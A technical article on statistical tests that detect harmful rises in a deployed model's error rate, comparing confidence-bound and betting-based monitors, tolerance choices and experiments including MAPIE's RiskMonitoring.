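Podkopaev and Ramdas test the constant-risk and running-risk versions, and Timans and colleagues test the risk at every step against a fixed limit b. If the target data are IID, the three conditions are equivalent. If the risk varies, the every-step null implies the running-risk null, because an average of numbers at most b is also at most b. The converse does not hold, because low risk at some steps can offset risk above b at others.

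A test with a guaranteed false-alarm probability for the running-risk null therefore has the same guarantee for the every-step null. A test built for the every-step null may alarm while the running risk is still acceptable, and that alarm can be correct because the every-step null may already be false.

Strictly speaking, the risk at each step can be recovered from the running risk, although Timans and colleagues write that only the reverse is possible. The risk at step t, r_t, equals t times the running risk at t, minus t − 1 times the running risk at t − 1. But this only works with exact values. At t = 10,000, an error of 0.001 in one of the two running risks becomes an error of about 10 in r_t, which lies between 0 and 1.

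The running risk reacts slowly because old data dilute new data. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.10 for 10,000 points and 0.25 from then on, with a limit of 0.15. After m further points, the running risk is

(1,000 + 0.25m) / (10,000 + m),

which exceeds 0.15 only when m is greater than 5,000. By then the model has made about 750 more errors than it would have made at its old risk. The every-step null is false from the first point after the shift. The delay also grows in proportion to the model's good record, so after 100,000 good points it would be 50,000 points. And this is only when the null becomes false. A test needs still more data to establish it, unless the user limits the dilution with windows or restarts.

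Dilution also makes the running risk slow to reflect an improvement. If the first 1,000 points have a risk of 0.25 and an engineer then lowers the risk to 0.10, the running risk stays above 0.15 for almost 2,000 more points.

The every-step null can instead be too strict. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.13 on weekdays and 0.18 at weekends. Its weekly average of about 0.144 is below the limit of 0.15, which may satisfy its user. But the every-step null is false from the first Saturday, so the guarantee against false alarms no longer applies.

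### Harm to a minority

Averages over users can also hide harm. Suppose the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40 for a tenth of users and stays at 0.10 for everyone else. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13. This is a rise of only 0.03, so a test with a tolerance of 0.05 should not raise an alarm.

A group that makes up a share g of users can raise the average risk past the tolerance only if its own risk rises by more than ε/g. In this example, the group's risk would have to exceed 0.60. With a tolerance of 0.05, the model could fail completely on a group that makes up less than 5% of users without violating the null.

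The obvious remedy is to run a separate test for each group. To keep the total false-alarm probability at δ, a user with G groups can give each test δ/G, so each bettor's wealth has to reach G/δ instead of 1/δ. With δ = 0.05 and ten groups, the threshold rises from 20 to 200. Because wealth grows exponentially when the risk is too high, the number of labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the threshold, in this case by 77%. For the group whose risk rose to 0.40, with a known limit of 0.15, the best possible bettor needs about 29 cases instead of 16. With 1,000 groups, it would need a little more than three times the original number.

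The scarcity of data from each group causes a longer delay. If a group makes up 10% of users, collecting 29 of its cases takes about 290 cases from the whole stream. For a group of 1%, it would take about 2,900.

Skipping the correction weakens the guarantee. Timans and colleagues run many tests in parallel, one for each possible setting of a model's decision threshold, and point out that their guarantee covers each test over time but not all of them together. *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* (2017) addresses a similar problem, testing many averages for changes larger than a set amount. Its test can establish that at least one average has changed by more than that amount, and a further step identifies which ones.

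Users also have to define the groups before they look at the errors, because picking a group that happens to look bad is another form of repeated testing. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a framework for diagnosing which groups are affected, but users who then monitor those groups should start the new tests on fresh data.

### Earlier tests for changes that matter

Medical researchers have long used non-inferiority trials to check whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. They choose the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, before the trial. Their null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse by at least that margin, so they need evidence to conclude that it is acceptable.

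Risk tests reverse this burden of proof, because their null hypothesis is that the model is still acceptable. A test may therefore raise no alarm only because there are too few labels. Timans and colleagues explain that one can swap the hypotheses and look for evidence that the risk is below the limit. That conclusion also holds for future data if the data are IID, but not if the distribution can change.

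In time-series statistics, researchers test for "relevant" changes. *Detecting Relevant Changes in the Mean of Non-Stationary Processes* (2018) tests the null hypothesis that the mean never moves further than a threshold from its initial value. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) measures the deviation from a long-term average instead.

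Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, developed a sequential version. To show how readily tests for any change raise alarms over harmless ones, they recorded the blood glucose of a volunteer with type 1 diabetes about every five minutes for 50 hours. An automatic insulin pump kept the volunteer's glucose from staying at dangerous levels long enough to do harm. Four standard monitoring methods, trained on about eight hours of overnight data, all raised an alarm before any reading left the range of 4 to 12 mmol/L. The new test, with a threshold of 4 mmol/L, never raised an alarm.

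Data from one volunteer are enough to show how sensitive the standard methods are, but not how well the new test detects real danger. Bastian and colleagues rely on simulations for that. Their null hypothesis is also two-sided, which makes sense for glucose but not for a model's error, because a large improvement would trigger an alarm.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) proposed a way to judge whether a shift is "malignant". They train a second classifier to tell source data from target data, then obtain true labels for the points it most confidently assigns to the target. If the original model's accuracy on those points is below a level the user chooses, they consider the shift harmful.

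They tried this on photographs of 100 objects, with half of the viewing angles as the source and the other half as the target. Their tests detected the shift, but the model's accuracy did not fall. They even found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right, and their method classified this shift as harmless too.

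The method needs few labels, but accuracy on the most unusual points can differ greatly from average accuracy on the target. Like other tests that use only inputs, it can also miss concept shift.

Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, replaces the null of equal distributions with the null that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. The test gives each point an outlier score and compares how often the two samples exceed various thresholds, with more weight on high scores. Users choose what the score measures, such as how unusual an input is or how large its prediction error is. The choice matters because typical inputs can also be hard to predict. In a dataset of iris flowers, two species overlap where the data are densest, so a test sample of typical flowers looked fine when scored for unusualness but worse when scored for prediction error.

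The test ignores improvements and gives little weight to changes among ordinary points, but it has no tolerance in units of loss. Its p-value is computed by comparing the data with samples that differ only by chance, so with enough data even a small excess of high scores will trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the test measures harm by outlier scores instead of a loss such as the drop in accuracy, and that it is valid only if the data are tested once.

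### Level and slope in a mortgage model

Sometimes a single measure of error mixes two problems that need different repairs. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which US borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance than a model expects, but the model may still identify the right ones. Xu describes the true log-odds of early repayment in month t as

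α_t + β_t × (the model's predicted log-odds).

The intercept α_t captures the overall level of repayments, and the slope β_t captures how strongly the model's scores relate to repayment. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, α_t is 0 and β_t is 1. Doubling all the predicted log-odds would halve the slope without changing the order of the borrowers, so the slope is not quite a measure of ranking.

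Xu tests the slope separately by taking the number of early repayments each month as given and considering only which loans were repaid early. The intercept multiplies every loan's odds of early repayment by the same factor, so it cancels out.

Xu set a tolerance of 0.10 for each quantity. This is fairly strict for the intercept, since a change of 0.10 raises a monthly repayment probability of 1.5% to only about 1.66%. For the slope, Xu subtracted 0.10 from a cautious early estimate, which put the boundary at 0.646.

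The final evaluation covered January 2016 to August 2025, with one model retrained every January and another frozen at the start. The level test first raised an alarm in January 2018 for both models, while the slope test never raised one for either. Under Xu's rules, the lender would correct the overall level but would not need to review how the scores relate to repayment.

A further test, for any change in the slope, did raise alarms. It signalled a decline for the frozen model in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise for the retrained model in August 2019. The frozen model's estimated slope over the whole period was 0.760, well above the boundary, so the decline was probably real but tolerable.

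Lenders who monitor only AUC would find these cases hard to tell apart. When Xu simulated repayments with a fixed slope, the simulations reproduced 70% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC (95% interval: 48% to 100%). All these results assume that the logistic formula fits and that borrowers' decisions are independent after accounting for the month's overall level.

### Setting the tolerance

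Podkopaev and Ramdas use tolerances of 0.05 and 0.10 in their experiments but do not derive them from costs. A rough calculation can do so. Suppose an alarm leads to a review that costs K, each error costs k, and N more cases will arrive before the next scheduled retraining. Ignoring a rise of d in the risk costs about k × d × N, so a review that would remove the excess errors is worthwhile if

d > K / (kN).

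With a review cost of $20,000, a cost of $50 per error and 10,000 cases, the break-even rise is 0.04. If the review would remove only half the excess errors, the break-even rise doubles to 0.08. If it would remove none, as with the ambiguous patients above, no rise justifies the review on these grounds.

The probability of a false alarm is at most δ. A false alarm costs the same $20,000, or more if it also stops a production line or leads a lender to refuse loans, two examples from Timans and colleagues. With δ = 0.05 and a test that ends at its first alarm, the expected cost of false alarms is at most $1,000 if each costs $20,000.

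For a busier service with 100,000 cases, the break-even rise falls to 0.004, which is hard to detect. If the source risk is 0.10, even the best bettor, with the tolerance set to zero, needs about 34,000 labelled cases to detect such a rise at δ = 0.05.

Someone who wants a prompt alarm when the risk rises by 0.05 has to set the tolerance well below 0.05 and accept some alarms about smaller rises. If the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.15, a test with a tolerance of 0.05 should stay silent, because the null is still true. If the source risk is known exactly, the best bettor needs about 1,770 labelled cases to raise an alarm with a tolerance of 0.03, and about 245 with no tolerance.

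Bastian and colleagues also offer a way to choose the threshold from the data. This can help describe how large a change the data support, but data on the errors alone can't show how much error a user can tolerate.

Regulators have largely left firms to set the tolerance. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems but gives no general figure. In the UK, financial firms have to set their own "impact tolerances", the most disruption they will accept in an important service. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that tolerances based on the length of an outage miss models that keep running while their answers get worse. Shelby's example is a credit model that becomes miscalibrated as the lender moves into a new group of customers. The model still processes every application on time, so the firm records no breach. Shelby wants firms to define in advance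 how much miscalibration counts as a failure.

Fixing the tolerance in advance also preserves the test's false-alarm guarantee, which no longer holds if a user sees the losses and then lowers the tolerance until the test alarms. Xu registered the tolerance before downloading the loan data.

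## The test built from two confidence bounds

A test for a rise in risk has to compare the model's risk on the source with its risk in deployment, and neither is known exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas put an upper bound on the source risk and a lower bound on the deployment risk. Their test raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

### The procedure and its guarantee

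The user chooses a tolerance ε and a false-alarm probability δ, then splits δ into a part δ_S for the source and a part δ_T for the target, usually half each. The test has three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute the model's average loss on a labelled holdout sample from the source and add a margin for sampling error. The result, U_S, falls below the true source risk R_S with probability at most δ_S.
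2. As labels arrive from the stream, update a lower confidence sequence L_t for the running risk. The probability that L_t ever exceeds the running risk is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm the first time that L_t > U_S + ε.

The source needs only an ordinary confidence bound, because the user computes it once. If labels arrive late or in batches, the user updates L_t when they come.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so the running risk never exceeds R_S + ε. If both bounds hold, then at every time t

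L_t ≤ running risk at t ≤ R_S + ε ≤ U_S + ε,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the two bounds to fail. The probability that one or the other fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), which is δ_S + δ_T = δ.

The same chain of inequalities works for a relative tolerance ρ, with (1 + ρ)U_S as the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed limit, the user doesn't need U_S and can assign all of δ to the target bound.

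The guarantee accounts for randomness in both the holdout sample and the stream. If the holdout sample contains too few errors, U_S can fall below R_S, and a stream whose risk stays exactly at the tolerance will then eventually trigger a false alarm. If someone monitors ten hospitals against the same holdout sample, a sample with too few errors affects all ten, so their false alarms would tend to occur together.

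### Formulas for the bounds

Each bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas compare amounts to a series of bets against every candidate risk m. As before, the lower bound is the smallest m for which the bettor's wealth is still below 1/δ (here δ stands for whichever share of the error probability the bound receives). The bounds differ in what a ticket pays when the loss is z:

- **Hoeffding:** exp(λ(z − m) − λ²/8)
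- **Empirical Bernstein:** exp(λ(z − m) − ψ(λ)(z − μ̂)²), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ
- **Betting:** 1 + λ(z − m)

Here μ̂ is a running average of the earlier losses, and λ is the size of the bet. The bettor may change λ from point to point but has to choose each λ_i before seeing the loss z_i.

For the Hoeffding ticket, setting the product of the payoffs equal to 1/δ, taking logarithms and solving for m gives

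L_t = (Σλ_i z_i − ln(1/δ) − Σλ_i²/8) / Σλ_i.

If the bound is computed only once, after n points, the best constant bet is λ = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n). This gives the classical lower bound, the average loss minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Applying the same formula to 1 − z gives an upper bound, the average loss plus the same margin.

The empirical-Bernstein bound has the same form, with ψ(λ_i)(z_i − μ̂_{i−1})² in place of λ_i²/8. For a holdout sample of n points, the recommended bet is

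λ_i = √(2 ln(1/δ) / (n σ̂²_{i−1})), capped at ½,

where σ̂²_{i−1} is the variance estimated from the earlier losses. For a stream with no final sample size, i·ln(1 + i) replaces n, so the bets shrink as data accumulate.

The betting ticket does not lead to an explicit formula. The bettor's wealth falls as m rises, however, so a computer can find the bound by searching over a grid of values. The extra work usually pays off because of an inequality that holds for 0 ≤ λ < 1 and x ≥ −1:

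exp(λx − ψ(λ)x²) ≤ 1 + λx.

With x = z − m, the right side is the betting ticket, and the left side is the empirical-Bernstein ticket with m in place of μ̂. Howard and colleagues proved that using μ̂ instead of m keeps the expected payoff at or below 1. The empirical-Bernstein ticket gives up some of the payoff so that one can solve its formula for m.

### Why rare errors call for a different bound

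The Hoeffding ticket deducts λ²/8 whatever the data. For small λ, ψ(λ) is close to λ²/2, so the empirical-Bernstein ticket deducts on average about λ²/2 times the variance of the loss. The two deductions are equal when the variance is ¼, the largest value possible for a loss between 0 and 1. The variance is that large only if the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, as for a classifier that is wrong half the time. A classifier with an error rate of 1% has a variance of about 0.01, so Hoeffding's bound allows for about 25 times the actual variance.

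Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved that for IID data, the margin of their empirical-Bernstein interval approaches the margin one would get from knowing the variance. For a one-sided bound, this is

σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss. With n = 1,000 and δ_S = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039 at any error rate. The variance-adaptive margin is about 0.026 at an error rate of 0.127, the source risk in the label-shift example. At an error rate of 1% the formula gives 0.008, although a real bound would be closer to 0.010 because the sample contains only about ten errors. With a tolerance of 0.05, a user with Hoeffding's bound would then raise no alarm until the error rate had gone from 1% to about 10%, compared with 7% for the tighter bound.

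### Which bounds remain valid when the risk drifts

The formulas above assume that every loss has the same expected value given the past. If the risk r_i changes from point to point, a product of exponential factors still gives a valid bound, but on the weighted average Σλ_i r_i / Σλ_i instead of the running risk. Because the recommended bets shrink over time, early points get more weight than late ones. If the risk starts high and then falls, the weighted average stays above the running risk, so the lower bound may also exceed the running risk. The betting bound also assumes constant risk.

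Using the same λ for every point would solve this, since equal weights turn the weighted average into the running risk. But then the margin is

ln(1/δ)/(λt) + ψ(λ)V_t/(λt),

where V_t is the sum of the squared deviations (z_i − μ̂_{i−1})² so far. The first term shrinks to zero, while the second levels off because V_t grows in proportion to t. A large λ gives a useful bound early that soon stops improving, and a small λ gives a poor bound early that becomes good later.

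Howard and colleagues avoid having to choose by dividing the starting capital among many values of λ according to a probability distribution F. Each share of the capital keeps its own λ forever. The total is still a fair or unfavourable game, so Ville's inequality applies to it, and the lower bound becomes

L_t = average loss − u(V_t)/t,

where u(v) is the largest s for which ∫ exp(λs − ψ(λ)v) dF(λ) stays below 1/δ. If F is a gamma distribution, this integral has a formula and a computer solves for s numerically. The result is the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein sequence. It adapts to the variance, remains valid when the risk drifts, and has a margin that shrinks roughly like σ√(ln t / t).

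The user can tune F to make the bound tightest at a chosen amount of data. A poor choice loosens the bound only slightly. For a similar boundary with a 5% error probability, Howard and colleagues calculated a margin of about 3.0 standard errors at the chosen point and 3.6 with a hundred times as much data. Computing time is a bigger drawback. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their explicit empirical-Bernstein formula was more than 500 times faster to compute than this bound.

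Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, give an explicit formula that also tracks a drifting mean. It was the tightest such formula they had found for samples of up to about a million points. For rare errors, its main advantage is speed. Their result for the width in long IID streams implies that, for a 0–1 loss with a 5% error rate, the margin is eventually about twice σ√(ln t / t) because such losses are very skewed. The numerical mixture avoids this extra width.

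The source sample does not drift, so users can combine a betting bound on the source with a conjugate-mixture sequence on the target, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do in their image experiments.

### The blind zone

With enough labelled data from a fixed target, L_t gets arbitrarily close to the true risk R_T but does not reliably exceed it, so the test can reliably detect a shift only if R_T is greater than U_S + ε. But the shift is already harmful when R_T is greater than R_S + ε. The gap between these two thresholds is U_S − R_S, and more deployment data do not help the test detect harmful shifts that fall within it.

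In the label-shift example, a shift is harmful once the risk exceeds 0.177. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 holdout points, which added a margin of about 0.025 to the source estimate, so the alarm threshold was about 0.202. If the share of class 1 shifts to between about 0.44 and 0.53, the shift is harmful, but the test cannot reliably detect it however long it runs.

The edges of the zone are approximate because the average loss on the holdout sample is random. With 1,000 points, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.0105. If the target risk is 0.19, roughly one holdout sample in eight would put the threshold low enough for an eventual alarm. If the target risk is 0.21, just above the zone, about one in five would put the threshold too high for an alarm. A user can be fairly sure of detecting a shift only if the risk reaches about 0.22.

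Uncertainty about the source also delays alarms for larger shifts. If the risk rises to 0.26 and δ_T = 0.05, the best possible bettor needs about 140 labelled points to show that the risk exceeds 0.177, but about 310 to show that it exceeds 0.202.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the holdout size, so halving it takes four times as many labels. For a source risk of 0.127 and δ_S = 0.05, the formulas above give:

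| Holdout points | Hoeffding margin | Variance-adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.077 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| 4,000 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

With 250 holdout points, even the better bound has a margin as large as the tolerance. Reducing the margin to 0.005 would take about 27,000 points.

Part of the zone comes from the choice of bound. When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the user can compute an exact binomial bound, which is valid here because the source data are checked only once. With 127 errors in 1,000 points, it gives a margin of about 0.019. Moving more of δ from the target to the source also helps, but only slightly. If δ is 0.1, raising δ_S from 0.05 to 0.09 shortens the variance-adaptive margin by about a tenth and leaves only 0.01 for the target.

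No valid test can remove the zone altogether. Even someone who knew the target risk exactly would have to judge from the holdout sample whether the source risk was more than ε lower. Users who can state a fixed limit avoid the problem. Others can lower ε, as they would to get earlier alarms.

The blind zone looks worse with a relative tolerance. If the same user accepts a 10% relative rise, the limit is 0.140 and the threshold is about 0.167, so the blind zone is about twice as wide as the rise the user accepted.

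### Simulations with label shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on the label-shift example, with the tolerance of 0.05 and the 1,000 holdout points described above. They tried 20 target shares of class 1, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9. For each one, they drew 2,000 target points in batches of 50 and repeated this 250 times.

Shifts that were more harmful led to more alarms and took fewer points to detect. The two variance-adaptive methods detected more shifts than Hoeffding's bound, and betting detected the most. The ranking was the same in tests for a 10% relative rise in the Brier score.

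Two of the 20 shares, about 0.48 and 0.52, fall in the blind zone. With only 2,000 target points, shifts beyond that zone are also hard to detect. Even testing only once, on all 2,000 points, would add a margin of about 0.023 on the target side, so the risk would have to be around 0.226 for an even chance of an alarm, which corresponds to a share of about 0.62. A confidence sequence needs a somewhat larger shift.

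They also compared the lower bounds on a fixed target with a share of 0.75. The betting bound was tighter than the conjugate-mixture bound only for small samples. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations with less variable data, by contrast, the betting intervals were the tightest. The ranking seems to depend on the data and the betting strategy, so a user who expects drift may lose little tightness by choosing the conjugate mixture.

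To simulate drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share from its source value of 0.25 to 0.85, in steps of 0.1 after every 200 points. Of the bounds they compared, only the conjugate-mixture sequence is valid here, and it consistently led to an alarm, though necessarily a late one. By the risk formula for this example, the current risk passes 0.177 after 400 points, but the running risk passes it only after about 950. The running risk reaches the alarm threshold of 0.202 after about 1,320 points, when the current risk is already 0.286.

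Another simulation shows that covariate shift alone can be very harmful. The two classes are equal in size. One clusters around the origin, and the other lies near a circle around it. In the source data, the outer points cover only a third of the circle, on one side, so a straight line separates the classes well. In the target data, they cover the whole circle, and the line misclassifies about two thirds of them, which raises the error rate from near zero to about a third. With a tolerance of 0.10 and only 100 holdout points, the test detected the shift after a small number of target points, since the rise in risk was large enough that the blind zone mattered little.

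### Experiments with corrupted images

To try the test on images, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits from MNIST. They gave it either clean digits or digits from MNIST-C, a collection of corrupted versions. The corruptions were motion blur, a zigzag line drawn across the image, and translation, which shifts the digit within the image. The tolerance was 0.10, and they ran the test 50 times for each condition.

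Only translation was consistently harmful, and five retrained networks gave the same result. People would probably consider it the mildest of the three corruptions because the digit remains perfectly legible, but a network that has seen only centred digits can fail on digits elsewhere in the image. All three corruptions are easy to see, so a sensitive test for any change in the images would very probably have raised an alarm for each.

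The second experiment monitored prediction sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The underlying network was about 80.5% accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled images to set the size of the prediction sets, so that miscoverage would be at most 0.1 with probability 0.95. They used another 1,000 to bound the source miscoverage, and the remaining test images for the stream. They set the tolerance to 0.05 and added fog at three levels of severity.

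Only the most severe fog consistently triggered an alarm. Rebuilding the sets for a miscoverage of 0.05 made them larger, and fog then reduced coverage less, but the most severe fog still triggered an alarm. The average set also grew as the fog thickened, a drawback that miscoverage does not measure.

These experiments show that the test can separate harmful from tolerable changes when the difference is large. They are less informative about ordinary deployment, because the researchers created every shift themselves and had the true labels immediately.

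*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* includes more recent results for the same test, with one new label per time step. When the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, the risk passed the limit at step 600 and the alarm came at about step 800. For a language model that received harder questions from step 200, the risk passed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 530. The test had these delays of 200 to 250 labels even with a high allowed false-alarm probability of 0.25, and lowering that probability would make them longer.

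### The implementation in MAPIE

The Python library MAPIE now includes the test as RiskMonitoring. According to the code in MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing*, it combines Hoeffding's bound on the source with the conjugate-mixture sequence on the target. The tolerance and the false-alarm probability both default to 0.05, and each bound gets half of the false-alarm probability.

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary for accurate models. With 1,000 reference points and half of the default false-alarm probability, its margin is 0.043, so a classifier with a 1% error rate would have an alarm threshold of about 0.103. A variance-adaptive bound would lower this to about 0.071. Users can compute such a threshold and pass it to the monitor. If they pass a fixed limit instead, the code still allots only half of the false-alarm probability to the target, which makes the test slower than necessary.

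The monitor's alarm flag also depends only on the latest lower bound. If the bound crosses the threshold and later falls back, the flag switches off, whereas the published procedure stops at the first crossing. Users who look at the flag only occasionally can therefore miss an alarm unless they also check the stored history of bounds.

The worked example in MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* uses simulated data with two classes and a logistic regression. The upper bound on the source risk is 0.080, so the threshold is 0.130. The monitor then processes three streams of 800 points each, in batches of 25. It raises no alarm on the stable stream, but it raises one on the stream that changes abruptly halfway through and on the stream that drifts slowly over the second half.

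The example has only one run of each case, so it shows how to use the software but not how often the software errs. The abrupt shift also had to be large, because after 400 points with a risk of at most 0.080, the running risk can exceed 0.130 by the end of the stream only if the risk in the second half averages more than 0.18.

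## The test built from bets against a fixed risk limit

Users who can state a fixed risk limit c don't need either confidence bound. They can bet directly against the claim that the risk is at most c at every step. Timans and colleagues built a monitor on this idea that needs no holdout sample and doesn't require the points in the stream to be independent.

Users who have a tolerance ε instead of a fixed risk limit can set c to U_S + ε, the alarm threshold of the two-bound test. The false-alarm probability is then at most δ_S plus the betting test's δ, and the blind zone remains.

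### The wealth process

The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a bet λ_i before each loss z_i arrives. After t points, the wealth is

W_t = (1 + λ_1(z_1 − c)) × (1 + λ_2(z_2 − c)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − c)).

The test raises an alarm when the wealth W_t first reaches 1/δ. W_t is the product of the same betting factors used in the confidence bounds, but computed only at the risk limit, m = c.

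Each bet has to lie between 0 and 1/c. A loss of 0 multiplies the wealth by 1 − λ_i c, so a bet above 1/c could put the bettor in debt. A negative bet would make money when the risk is below the limit, even though the null hypothesis allows such a risk.

Given the past, W_{t−1} and λ_t are known numbers and only z_t is random. If the null is true, r_t is at most c, so

E[W_t | past] = W_{t−1}(1 + λ_t(r_t − c)) ≤ W_{t−1}.

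The wealth is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the false-alarm probability is at most δ. This holds for any shift that keeps the risk within the limit. The data need not be independent, because r_t is the expected loss given the past.

For the same reason, dependence can make the null false even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases, but its errors cluster, so that the chance of an error is 40% after another error and about 3% after a correct prediction. With a limit of 0.10, the risk exceeds the limit after every error. A bettor who bets only after errors would typically need seven or eight bets, or about 150 cases, to reach a wealth of 10. The resulting alarm would be correct for this null, but a user who cares about the average error rate would not want it.

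Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved that these are the only fair bets when the risk is exactly c at every step. A fair bet must pay 1 on average under every distribution on [0, 1] with mean c, so its payoff must be a straight line in z. Every process that starts at 1 and is a nonnegative martingale for all such streams is therefore a product of the factors above, and the bettor can choose only the sizes of the bets.

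### How much to bet

When the risk is above the limit, wealth grows fastest in the long run if the bettor maximises the expected logarithm of each factor. John Kelly proposed this rule in 1956 for binary outcomes with known probabilities. If the loss is 0 or 1 and the true error rate is r, the bettor maximises

r ln(1 + λ(1 − c)) + (1 − r) ln(1 − λc),

which gives λ = (r − c) / (c(1 − c)). An error then multiplies the wealth by r/c, and a correct prediction multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − c).

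These two factors are the likelihood ratios of Abraham Wald's classical sequential test, which compares two known error rates. Podkopaev and Ramdas did not use Wald's test because it requires known distributions. The betting test replaces the unknown r with an estimate from earlier losses. A poor estimate slows the test, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

As an example, take a model that outputs prediction sets, with a limit of 0.10 on miscoverage and δ = 0.1. Suppose the true miscoverage has risen to 0.20. The best bet is 0.10/0.09 ≈ 1.11, so each miss doubles the wealth and each success reduces it by a ninth. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

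0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044

per point. To reach a wealth of 10, it has to grow by ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which takes about 52 points.

With this fixed bet, the test amounts to counting misses. It raises an alarm once the number of misses reaches 2.8 plus 14.5% of the number of points so far. That requires 4 misses after 7 points and 18 after 100. The alarm time varies a lot between streams because the number of misses in 52 points has a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 2.9.

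A higher limit makes the same miscoverage of 0.20 much harder to detect:

| Limit c | Best bet λ | Growth of log wealth per point | Points to reach a wealth of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.16 | 0.140 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.044 | 52 |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.0090 | 255 |
| 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.0013 | 1,750 |

For small excesses, the growth rate is roughly (r − c)² / (2c(1 − c)). Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the excess, which alone would quadruple the waiting time, and the larger denominator makes the wait almost five times as long. A user who adds a margin of 0.05 to avoid alarms about small rises therefore waits about 200 data points longer to detect this one.

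Betting too much delays detection more than betting too little. With a limit of 0.10 and a true rate of 0.20, a bettor who stakes half the best amount needs about 65 data points to detect the excess risk, while one who stakes twice the best amount needs about 123. With a bet of 5, the wealth tends to shrink even though the risk is twice the limit.

To find a good bet from data, one can look for the λ that would have worked best on the earlier losses. This λ solves the equation

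average of (z_i − c) / (1 + λ(z_i − c)) = 0.

Solving it numerically at every step is slow. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore replace 1/(1 + y) with 1 − y, which is accurate when y is small. This gives the closed form that Timans and colleagues use:

λ_t = (μ̂ − c) / (σ̂² + (μ̂ − c)²),

where μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the earlier losses. They set the bet to 0 if the formula gives a negative number and cap it at 1/(2c), so that no single point can cost the bettor more than half the wealth.

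For rare errors, this formula gives bets that are too small. In the miscoverage example, using the true mean and variance gives a bet of 0.59, about half the best one, because a miss makes y too large for the approximation. This raises the expected wait from 52 points to 63. With a limit of 0.15, the approximation is better, and the wait rises only from 255 points to 266. In practice, the bettor also needs time to learn the mean and variance.

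### Old data and sliding windows

A long period of low miscoverage slows the test in two ways. The first occurs when the bettor never changes the bet. Suppose miscoverage is 0.05 for 1,000 points and then jumps to 0.20. A constant bet of 1.11 loses so much wealth before the jump that the bettor needs about 1,790 points after it to reach a wealth of 10. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the same problem for monitors in general.

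The closed-form bet avoids most of this loss, because it drops to zero while the average loss is below the limit. But that average covers the whole stream, including the low losses before the jump, so it takes about 500 more points to exceed 0.10, and the bettor stakes nothing until then. For a constant bet, Timans and colleagues also derive an approximate worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the time before the shift. The worst case is a model that made no errors before the shift.

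A sliding window that counts only the most recent S points shortens the detection delay. Whether the false-alarm guarantee still holds depends on what the window covers. If it covers only the mean and variance used to set each bet, the bet still depends only on past data, so the false-alarm probability remains at most δ for any window length. But a short window makes the bets more erratic, which slows detection.

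If the window also removes old factors from the wealth, the guarantee fails, because the bettor gets back the money lost on earlier points. Suppose miscoverage stays at exactly 0.10 and the test multiplies only the last 50 factors, with a constant bet of 1.11. A window then triggers an alarm if it contains at least 11 misses, which happens with a probability of about 0.9%. A stream of 2,000 points contains 40 non-overlapping windows of this length, so the chance of a false alarm is at least 31%, well above the guaranteed limit of 10%, and it approaches 100% as the stream gets longer.

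Timans and colleagues describe their window as discarding past observations, for example from the estimates behind the bet. They warn that short windows can make false alarms more likely. A user who wants the guarantee should apply the window only to the bets.

### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the risk exceeded the limit at some time, but the risk may have fallen back since. Suppose the wealth rises to 6 because of a software fault, which an engineer then repairs. With the bet from the miscoverage example, an ordinary miss just after the repair doubles the wealth to 12 and triggers the alarm. The alarm is correct, because the null hypothesis became false during the fault, but the model no longer needs fixing.

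Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, discuss the same issue for tests of whether one forecaster is better than another. In their example, the first forecaster is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test of the claim that the first forecaster is never better will reject it, even though the second is clearly the better choice. They call this claim a strong null and prefer to test a weak null about average performance.

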